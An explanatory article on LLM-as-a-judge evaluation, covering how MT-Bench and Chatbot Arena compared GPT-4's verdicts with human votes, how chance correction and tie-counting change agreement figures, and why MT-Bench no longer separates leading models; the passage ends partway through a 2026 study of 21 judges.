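# LLM-as-a-judge: how MT-Bench established model-based evaluation, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

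## Why language models came to grade other language models

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model (LLM), the judge, grade text produced by another, the candidate. A researcher gives the judge a question, the candidate's answer and instructions on what to look for. The judge returns a score, or names the better of two answers, often with a written explanation. Researchers use these verdicts to rank chatbots, compare versions of a model during development and produce training data. The practice became standard after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people matched one another.

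Language models came to grade other language models because people often ask chatbots for things that have no answer key. Many standard tests of language models are multiple-choice exams that a simple program can mark against a key. One example is MMLU, a large collection of exam questions across many subjects. A program cannot mark an engaging travel post about Hawaii this way, because good posts may not share a single sentence and a dull one may contain no error. Tests with a key also miss much of what users care about. Zheng and colleagues observed that MMLU could not effectively distinguish chat assistants from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the assistants.

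Human preferences remain the standard against which researchers check other ways of grading open-ended answers, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher US$140 to rate 200 stories, and needed over a week from recruitment to the last rating. A language model did the same job in a few hours for less than US$5. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the price of a thousand comparisons by crowdworkers at $300. They paid $242 per model for human verdicts on its answers to 805 instructions, an expense that recurs with every new version.

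Paying human graders does not guarantee good grades either. Chiang and Lee hired teachers because earlier research had found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could not distinguish stories written by humans from those written by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Dubois and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, but they tested 34 workers and kept only the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. The human judgments used as the standard in that study therefore partly reflected the researchers' preferences.

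### Counting shared words

The older way to avoid human graders was to write one good answer in advance and measure how closely each machine answer resembled it. The two dominant measures were BLEU, which came from machine translation, and *ROUGE* (2004), which was introduced for summaries. ROUGE counts the word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with human-written ones.

BLEU and ROUGE are both based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Precision is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the machine's answer, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number in the reference text. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for several lengths of n-gram and penalizes very short answers. The simplest form of ROUGE is close to single-word recall.

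*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a short example of what goes wrong. The reference text is "people like foreign cars". The first two rows below are sentences from the paper, and the third changes one word of the reference to reverse its meaning. For simplicity, BLEU here uses only single words and word pairs.

| Machine answer | Same meaning? | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU (to pairs) | Single-word recall |
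|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | yes | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| people like visiting places abroad | no | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| people dislike foreign cars | no, the opposite | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The ranking is exactly upside down. The faithful paraphrase comes last, and the sentence that contradicts the reference comes first.

These measures were useful in translation, where they began. In the translation data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, BLEU's correlation with human judgment was above 0.9 for most language pairs (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation). Those figures compare whole translation systems, though, so errors on single sentences can cancel out. A Czech sentence also has far fewer good English translations than a remark in conversation has good replies.

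Scoring text by its overlap with a reference broke down for conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes an exchange in which one speaker suggests a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is zero. Across a sample of Twitter conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for the usual form of BLEU and 0.12 for ROUGE. On technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, both figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while two halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. On one set of test conversations, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found correlations of −0.88 for BLEU and −0.80 for a form of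 ROUGE, so the replies with more overlap tended to come from the systems people liked less.

Instead of requiring exact word matches, BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to each word in its context, so "imported" can match "foreign". This largely fixes the car example. It doesn't help with the movie example, because accepting an invitation and declining it mean different things, and there is only a single reference to compare against. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) had already concluded that the field needed a method that evaluates a reply in its own context instead of comparing it with what a human said.

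### Grading without a reference

Reference-free evaluation means grading an answer without a sample answer or answer key to compare it with. Before chat models, few programs could do this well for more than a narrow task. With chat models, it only required writing a prompt. The template in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) names the task (say, news summarisation), names and defines one quality (say, fluency), sets a scale from 0 to 100, and then supplies the article and the summary. A few simple rules extract the score from ChatGPT's response. A second version adds one line with a human summary, which turns the same model into a reference-based grader.

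On SummEval, a collection of machine summaries with human ratings, ChatGPT's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, against roughly 0.17 to 0.21 for three forms of ROUGE. ChatGPT's prompt did not include a human-written reference summary, and adding one lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.40. Wang and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that ROUGE could still do very well on test sets whose human ratings relied heavily on a reference. A measure's apparent quality therefore depends partly on how people made the ratings.

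Zheng and colleagues sorted the ways of questioning a judge into three formats, which researchers can also combine.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question with two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Comparing the answers side by side suits fine distinctions, but the number of pairs grows quickly. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* candidates, so ten candidates make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and the judge must compare every pair on every question. Dubois and colleagues avoided this by comparing every candidate with one fixed opponent, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and reporting the share of questions on which the candidate won. The number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the ranking of any two candidates depends on how each performs against a third model.

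In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer on its own, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built. A hundred candidates therefore need only a hundred sets of scores. But two answers of slightly different quality may easily get the same score, and scores shift if the judge changes. In Chiang and Lee's data, text-davinci-003 gave the human stories an average of 3.99 for enjoyment on a scale of 1 to 5, while ChatGPT gave them 2.44. For GPT-2's stories, the averages were 3.84 and 1.59. Each judge rated the human stories higher, but comparing text-davinci-003's 3.84 for GPT-2 with ChatGPT's 2.44 for the human writers would suggest that GPT-2 wrote better stories. This matters in practice because companies update and withdraw their models, so last year's scores may come from a judge that nobody can run any more.

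Reference-guided grading gives the judge a worked solution to compare with the candidate's answer. Zheng and colleagues used it for mathematics, where problems have definite solutions. But somebody has to write a correct solution, which brings back some of the labour the judge was supposed to save. A reference may also add little where many different answers are good, as the small drop on SummEval suggests.

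### The forerunners of 2023

To replace human graders, a model must meet several requirements besides low cost. It must agree with people and give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Its verdict should not depend on an answer's length or on which model wrote it. It must recognise a correct answer, and its score must measure the quality the researcher cares about. All this must remain true once developers start training the models being graded to score well. The studies that appeared in the first half of 2023 concentrated on agreement and tested most of the other requirements lightly or not at all.

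Chiang and Lee submitted their paper in January and knew of no earlier one on the idea. They gave four language models the same instructions and questions as three certified English teachers, and had all of them rate 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2 for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. The teachers rated the human stories higher on all four counts. So did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, but two weaker models showed no clear preference, an early sign that the choice of judge matters. Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Chiang and Lee compared text-davinci-003's ratings with the teachers' average using Kendall's tau, which is −1 for reversed orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. Tau was between 0.12 and 0.22 for grammar, cohesion and enjoyment, and about 0.4 for relevance. The teachers also agreed only weakly with each other on grammar.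 In a second experiment, on news headlines that an automatic attack had garbled by swapping in synonyms, ChatGPT was more lenient than the teachers but also ranked the garbled headlines below the originals.

Telling human fiction from GPT-2's is easier than the tests that followed, and the experiment did not compare chatbots of similar quality. Chiang and Lee advised against using a model to grade anything that depends on factual knowledge. They recommended model evaluation for quick checks during development, with human evaluation before release.

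In late March came G-Eval, from a team at Microsoft. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, first have the model write out its own evaluation steps from a short description of the criterion, then have it fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. They found that the model nearly always answered in whole numbers and often favoured one of them, which left many answers tied. Their remedy was to weight each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it:

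score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

If the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the answer gets 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling its response twenty times. On SummEval, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. This was far above ROUGE's correlation but closer to the 0.47 of UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation. Leaving out the written evaluation steps lowered the correlation by only about 0.01. Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries and short dialogue replies, which left open whether a judge could handle the much wider range of requests that chat assistants receive. They also worried that a model might favour machine-generated text.

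At the end of the same month, LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (2023) took up those wider requests with far less caution about evidence. It announced a chatbot that a team mainly from American universities had trained for about $300. To evaluate it, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, collected answers from five chatbots, and put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt for GPT-4 to score, each out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and the headline credited it with 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A note marked with an asterisk acknowledged that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

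The post's own table shows why the asterisk matters. Vicuna's total on the same 80 questions was 638 when GPT-4 graded its answers alongside ChatGPT's, and 704 when it graded them alongside those of Alpaca, a weaker chatbot. An answer's score out of 10 thus depended on the answer it was paired with, so a ratio of two such totals is hard to read as a percentage of quality. LMSYS reported that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics, but gave no comparison with human ratings.

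In May, AlpacaFarm made that comparison for the kind of instructions people give chatbots. Dubois and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to try out training methods without paying human annotators each time, so they built 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts. When choosing between two answers, the simulated pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, and another human agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Neither figure is high, since random guessing would give 50% agreement. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the simulated annotators and $300 with humans.

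Simulated feedback looked much more reliable for ranking models than for single verdicts. Across the training methods and existing models that AlpacaFarm compared, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 without the ready-made models, which were easy to rank because they ranged from a raw base model to GPT-4. The simulated annotators still misplaced some models. People slightly preferred the best AlpacaFarm model to a ChatGPT restricted to short answers, but the simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT by a wide margin.

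Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that their instructions were fairly simple and involved no follow-up questions, and that every model they trained started from the same small base model. They also acknowledged assuming a judge much more powerful than the candidates. A laboratory building the strongest model of its day has no such judge. Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Vicuna, wrote that nobody had yet studied the approach systematically. Their study used harder questions with follow-ups and compared GPT-4's verdicts with thousands of human votes.

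## What MT-Bench tested and what it found

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (finding information in a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns ("MT" stands for multi-turn). The model being tested answers a first request and then receives a follow-up, which often cannot be understood without the first answer.

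For example, the candidate must write a blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In a mathematics question, it must find *f*(2), which is 0, for *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14. It must then find an *x* at which *f*(*x*) = 0, so a candidate that got the first part right already has an answer, *x* = 2.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the value of follow-up questions with an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, which the team had trained from LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT, both answered correctly that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases from the answer options, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, as most people would.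 It also called that answer accurate, although Vicuna wrongly wrote that the purchases may push mortgage rates up. Central banks' bond purchases normally push interest rates down.

In pairwise comparison, the judge is prompted to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must write a short explanation before giving its verdict as a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie. The prompt doesn't weight the six criteria, so a verdict for A may rest on accuracy in one case and on creativity in the next. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had merged these qualities into one measure and largely neglected safety.

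To evaluate the second turn, the final prompt shows the judge both complete conversations and asks it to concentrate on the second question. An earlier version put the two turns in separate prompts, and GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which assistant had written what. In one case, the user had asked for a plan based on "your second example", which was a Dalí painting for Assistant A and the *Mona Lisa* for Assistant B. GPT-4 marked A down for not writing about the *Mona Lisa*. A candidate's MT-Bench score is the average of the single-answer grades for its 160 answers.

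### The human votes

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 questions from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. Each person saw two answers from unnamed models and voted on the first turn, then the second. This produced about 3,000 votes.

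The paper calls these labellers experts in the sense that they were more skilled than average crowdworkers. They judged randomly chosen questions, so a history student may well have graded code. They could skip up to five questions, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, with at least one difference: the labellers were also told to use the tie button sparingly.

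The second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that the same team opened in April 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It ranks the models using a rating system like the one used in chess. Visitors are unpaid and need no account. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations, from 2,114 IP addresses, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude judge the same pairs of answers.

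In MT-Bench, several people vote on the same pair of answers to a fixed question, which makes it possible to measure how often they agree with one another. Chatbot Arena covers whatever people happen to ask, but only the visitor who asked the question votes on the answers, so agreement between people can't be measured from its votes.

### How often GPT-4 and people agreed

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it both with and without ties.

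| Graders | Votes | Ties included (chance: 33%) | Ties excluded (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | MT-Bench, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | MT-Bench, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a human | MT-Bench, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | MT-Bench, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a human | Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The famous claim of over 80% agreement comes from the last column, which excludes ties. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted a change of verdict as a tie. On the first turn, removing ties cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans from 1,343 to 859. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human gave the same verdict on only about a third of the 484 discarded comparisons. Humans agreed with each other on a little over a quarter of the discarded comparisons between humans. GPT-4 therefore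 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but neither was reliable on close calls.

Excluding ties also makes weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with humans 83% of the time and Claude 84%, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, agreement was 54% for GPT-3.5, 53% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4. The weaker judges gave a usable verdict less often. Of roughly 3,060 comparisons per judge, 1,475 remained for Claude after excluding ties and 1,944 for GPT-4.

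GPT-4's single scores matched human judgments nearly as well as its direct comparisons did, once Zheng and colleagues converted the scores into wins, losses and ties. They agreed with humans in 85% of non-tied cases on the first turn and 84% on the second. With ties included, agreement dropped to 60% and 59%, partly because two answers often received the same score. Zheng and colleagues considered this trade-off acceptable because single scoring needs far fewer calls to the judge.

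Agreement also depended heavily on the gap between the two models' win rates. GPT-4 and humans agreed about 70% of the time when the win rates were similar, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. The average of 85% therefore depends on the six models chosen, which ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model that could barely hold a conversation. It would have been lower for six evenly matched chatbots. For a developer choosing between two versions of the same model, agreement would be closer to 70%.

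The comparison with humans is also limited, because raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance and because it is easier for a model to do as well as one other person than as well as the majority of several people.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help humans judge better. But people who had agreed with GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other side, and some of them might have found that reasonable too. The result could mean that GPT-4's explanations pointed out something the dissenting voters had missed, or only that a fluent explanation is persuasive when two answers are close. Showing some voters an equally fluent case against GPT-4's verdict would have helped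 to separate these possibilities.

### Scores that MMLU could not reproduce

Having found that GPT-4's single scores tracked human votes, Zheng and colleagues used them to compare models with and without training on conversations.

| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
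| Vicuna-7B, trained on all conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on all conversations | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 8.99 |

LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B score about the same on MMLU, but on MT-Bench LLaMA-13B scores 2.61 and Vicuna-7B scores 6.00. MT-Bench thus measures a difference between base models and assistants that MMLU does not detect.

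In the third row, training on three thousand conversations barely changed the model's MMLU score but more than doubled its MT-Bench score, almost to the level reached with the full data. Zheng and colleagues wrote that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and they treated that style as approximately what humans prefer. But they had selected the conversations from a set in which GPT-4 wrote the replies. This makes the row harder to interpret, because GPT-4 was grading a model trained to write like GPT-4, and it is unclear from the score alone whether the answers were better or just more familiar to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of benchmark together.

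### The argument for replacing human graders

These results support a larger argument, which many users of the method rely on without spelling it out:

1. Human preference is the right target when grading open-ended answers.
2. A judge matches human preferences as well as people match one another.
3. The judge's verdicts are stable.
4. Its errors favour no one, so they cancel out over many questions.
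5. It can tell a right answer from a wrong one.
6. What holds for the models and tasks in the study carries over to new ones.
7. Therefore, judges can replace most human labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested only the second premise on a large scale. They assumed the first, calling human evaluation the gold standard. Their tests of answer order, length, self-preference and mathematics bear on the third, fourth and fifth premises, but these tests were small. The self-preference test gave no clear answer, and the others found problems. Chatbot Arena gives the sixth premise some support because its questions came from the public, though the models were of the same generation. Their conclusion was more modest than the seventh line, describing the method as a scalable way to approximate human preferences and a promising alternative to human evaluation.

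High agreement does not establish the other premises. Suppose people prefer model X on 500 questions and model Y on another 500, and a judge agrees with them on 850 of the 1,000. If its 150 errors favor each model equally often, the judge also reports a draw. If all 150 turn a win for Y into a win for X, it reports that X wins 650 to 350. The agreement rate is 85% in both cases. A developer who wants to know which model is better needs the fourth premise to hold at least as much as the second.

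The first and fifth premises can also conflict. If human preference were the whole target, an error that voters overlook would not count against the answer, or against a judge that overlooked it too. But most people who use a judge treat preference as a stand-in for quality, which fails when a person and a judge both like an answer that is confidently wrong. The graduate students and GPT-4 could have agreed perfectly about the Federal Reserve answer without noticing its mistake about mortgage rates.

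Someone who uses an LLM judge only to tell a chatbot from a base model needs very little of the argument for trusting it, as the near-100% agreement on unequal pairs suggests. Training a model on the judge's scores requires nearly all of that argument, since training can amplify whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### The benchmarks that followed

The method spread quickly as new benchmarks used model judges with different questions. One of these, AlpacaEval, grew out of AlpacaFarm. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), it began as a tool for developing models and later became a public leaderboard, with more than 120 models by 2024. As in AlpacaFarm, the judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In AlpacaEval, the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge is also based on it. A model's win rate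 is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The length-controlled version adjusts this rate for a preference for longer answers.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which also automates the choice of questions. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The team discarded low-scoring prompts and took two from each of 250 topics. To grade a candidate, GPT-4 Turbo first answers each of the 500 prompts itself, then compares the candidate's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, in both orders. This takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20 per candidate. In a check of 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's selection agreed with the majority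 of three other language models 85.6% of the time.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, introduced *WildBench*. They objected that MT-Bench's 80 questions were too few for a comprehensive evaluation, that AlpacaEval had more than 20 requests for recipes, and that coding made up over 57% of Arena-Hard. They drew 1,024 tasks from more than a million real conversations with chatbots and kept a similar mix of topics. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge. For an essay on the G20 summit, the judge checks whether the text has more than 1,200 words and includes references to ancient Indian history, as the user requested. Two language models drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them.

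All three teams tested their benchmarks by comparing the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, so human votes remained the standard even though the benchmarks no longer collected their own. Each team found that its own benchmark matched the Arena best. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena, while Li and colleagues report 0.92 and Lin and colleagues 0.89. The three figures come from different sets of models, and the last uses a different measure of correlation. A correlation with the Arena is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included.

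### What people use judges for in 2025 and 2026

Comparing models is still a central use of LLM judges. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) tested a new training method on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) classed 37 of the studies it covered (75.5%) as evaluation and benchmarking.

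Researchers also use LLM judges to filter training and test data. *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models the contents of books, had a Llama model rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only the pairs rated 10. For one book, this reduced 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed. After being checked against human labels, a second Llama model graded the answers in the experiments.

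A third use is training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to decide whether an answer in a conversation satisfies a given principle, such as clarity. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and learns to produce the kind that receive higher rewards. This raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 44.0 to 55.6 on the second version of Arena-Hard. A different judge gave those scores, so the experiment shows that training with one judge's rewards also raised the scores given by another.

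Specialists use LLM judges because expert time is scarce. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a dental hygiene coaching simulator. Faculty could not feasibly rate all the generated data, so a judge reviews the training data and the resulting models. Before experts check a judge, the procedure tests whether its scores are usable, agree with other judges' scores, and show no detectable preference for models from its own family.

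Some researchers also use "LLM-as-a-judge" to mean labelling human-written text, such as posts or news articles. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls this use "LLM-as-annotator" and recommends that researchers state which use they mean. The distinction matters because a model that grades chatbots well may not label human writing well.

Few of these uses depend on LLM judges being able to replace people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. It concluded that LLM judges should complement expert evaluation rather than replace it.

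### Why MT-Bench no longer separates leading models

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models little room to score higher. By September 2025, the models that Wang and colleagues compared, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, had scores close together near the top of the scale.

| Model | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 8.93 | 54.2 |
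| o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.38 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 |

The first three models rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. The training that raised Qwen3-32B's Arena-Hard v2 score by 11.6 points raised its MT-Bench score only from 9.38 to 9.50.

Differences this small are hard to tell from noise when a benchmark has only 80 questions. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's 160 scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of its average is 1.5/√160, or about 0.12. If the scores are also independent, two models would need to differ by about 0.33 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek R1 differ by 0.11.

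In 2024, Li and colleagues tested how well MT-Bench could tell 20 leading models apart by counting the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Of the 190 pairs, MT-Bench separated 22.6%, while Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. MT-Bench's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's, which shows that a benchmark can put models in roughly the right order overall and still be of little help in choosing between closely ranked models.

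Changing the judge makes comparisons even less certain. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) used a corrected version of MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and its scores averaged 0.8 points lower than the original ones. That difference is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest MT-Bench scores in the table above.

Other benchmarks have also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores approach its ceiling. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which the paper classes as high saturation. Older benchmarks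 and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and those with open-ended questions were not clearly less so. MMLU is also saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90 on it and that recent reports on such models often leave it out.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if models have mastered the task. MT-Bench scores cannot show whether they have, because a score near 10 may mean that an answer has almost no faults or that the judge missed them. Harder questions postpone the problem. The first version of Arena-Hard appeared in 2024, and by September 2025 the best models were winning more than 90% of its comparisons. Its makers replaced it with a version that uses new prompts and a stronger opponent.

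## What agreement with humans shows

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, is hard to interpret on its own because some matches happen by chance. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are harmless and a judge calls every answer harmless. The judge will agree with a careful human grader 95% of the time, but its verdicts won't help distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

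### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, compares raw agreement with the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed raw agreement. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often two graders would match if each gave every verdict at their usual rate without looking at the item. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the judge that calls everything harmless, *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as *p*ₒ, so kappa is 0.

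The table below applies the formula to the agreement figures from Zheng and colleagues, using chance rates of 33% with ties and 50% without. The judge in the last row is a Vicuna-13B that the team trained on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

| Graders | Votes | Raw, with ties | Kappa | Raw, without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | MT-Bench, first turn | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
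| Two humans | MT-Bench, first turn | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and a human | MT-Bench, second turn | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two humans | MT-Bench, second turn | 67% | 0.51 | 82% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 and a human | Chatbot Arena | 64% | 0.46 | 87% | 0.74 |
| Trained Vicuna-13B and a human | Chatbot Arena | 57% | 0.36 | 86% | 0.71 |

These values are approximate because the 33% and 50% rates of chance agreement are based on graders using every verdict equally often, while Cohen's formula uses the actual rates. The published vote counts imply that, on the first turn, people declared a tie in about 21% of votes, and GPT-4 either declared a tie or changed its verdict with the order of the answers in about 26%. If wins were split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement was about 35%. Kappa with ties is then 0.48 for GPT-4 and a human and 0.43 for two humans, which is close to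 the approximate values.

Agreement is lower when measured by kappa, both between GPT-4 and people and among people, but GPT-4 still agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The results don't support the stronger claim that it agrees with them better. The gap between GPT-4's 85% and people's 81% is a little under two standard errors even if every comparison is treated as independent, and the comparisons weren't independent because each person cast many votes. The two percentages also cover different questions, since the 85% leaves out every pair of answers for which GPT-4's verdict changed with their order, and those pairs were probably the closer ones.

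Correcting for chance also doesn't show which way a judge errs. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, kappa is 0.70 whether the judge's errors are evenly spread or all favour model X.

### Counting ties

How ties are counted can change an agreement figure more than the choice of judge does. Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 125 pairs of answers. The person picks a winner in 100 pairs and calls the other 25 ties. Of those 100 pairs, the judge picks the same winner in 68, the other answer in 12 and a tie in 20. The judge also calls a tie in 8 of the 25 pairs the person called ties.

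The agreement rate between the judge and a person depends on how ties are counted. Dropping every pair that either one called a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did for their headline figure, leaves 80 of the 125 pairs and 85% agreement. Dropping only the pairs that the person called a tie leaves 100 pairs and 68% agreement, because the judge's 20 ties count as misses. Keeping all 125 pairs gives 76 matches, or 61%.

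All three figures are correct. The first may suit a researcher who plans to ignore the judge's ties and wants to know how far to trust its other verdicts. But it makes weaker judges look more reliable than they are, including GPT-3.5, Claude and the trained Vicuna-13B.

### A study of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of judges to date, mixes two of these conventions, which makes its main result look more dramatic than it is. The study used 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The models' release dates ranged from April 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B) to March 2026 (GPT-5.4, among others).

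Norman and colleagues tested the judges on three sets of questions: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert votes, 350 items from JudgeBench labeled for objective correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench in which one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". To measure agreement, they had each judge give one verdict per item and compared it with the human label. In further runs, they repeated the same questions, swapped the order of the answers, and checked whether the judges preferred longer answers.

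All judges ran at temperature 0, which minimizes variation in a model's output. For most models that can reason at length before answering, the team turned reasoning off or limited it to keep the judges comparable and prevent them from running out of space before reaching a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, could use only 128 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. The results may therefore understate how well these models can judge when allowed to reason at length.

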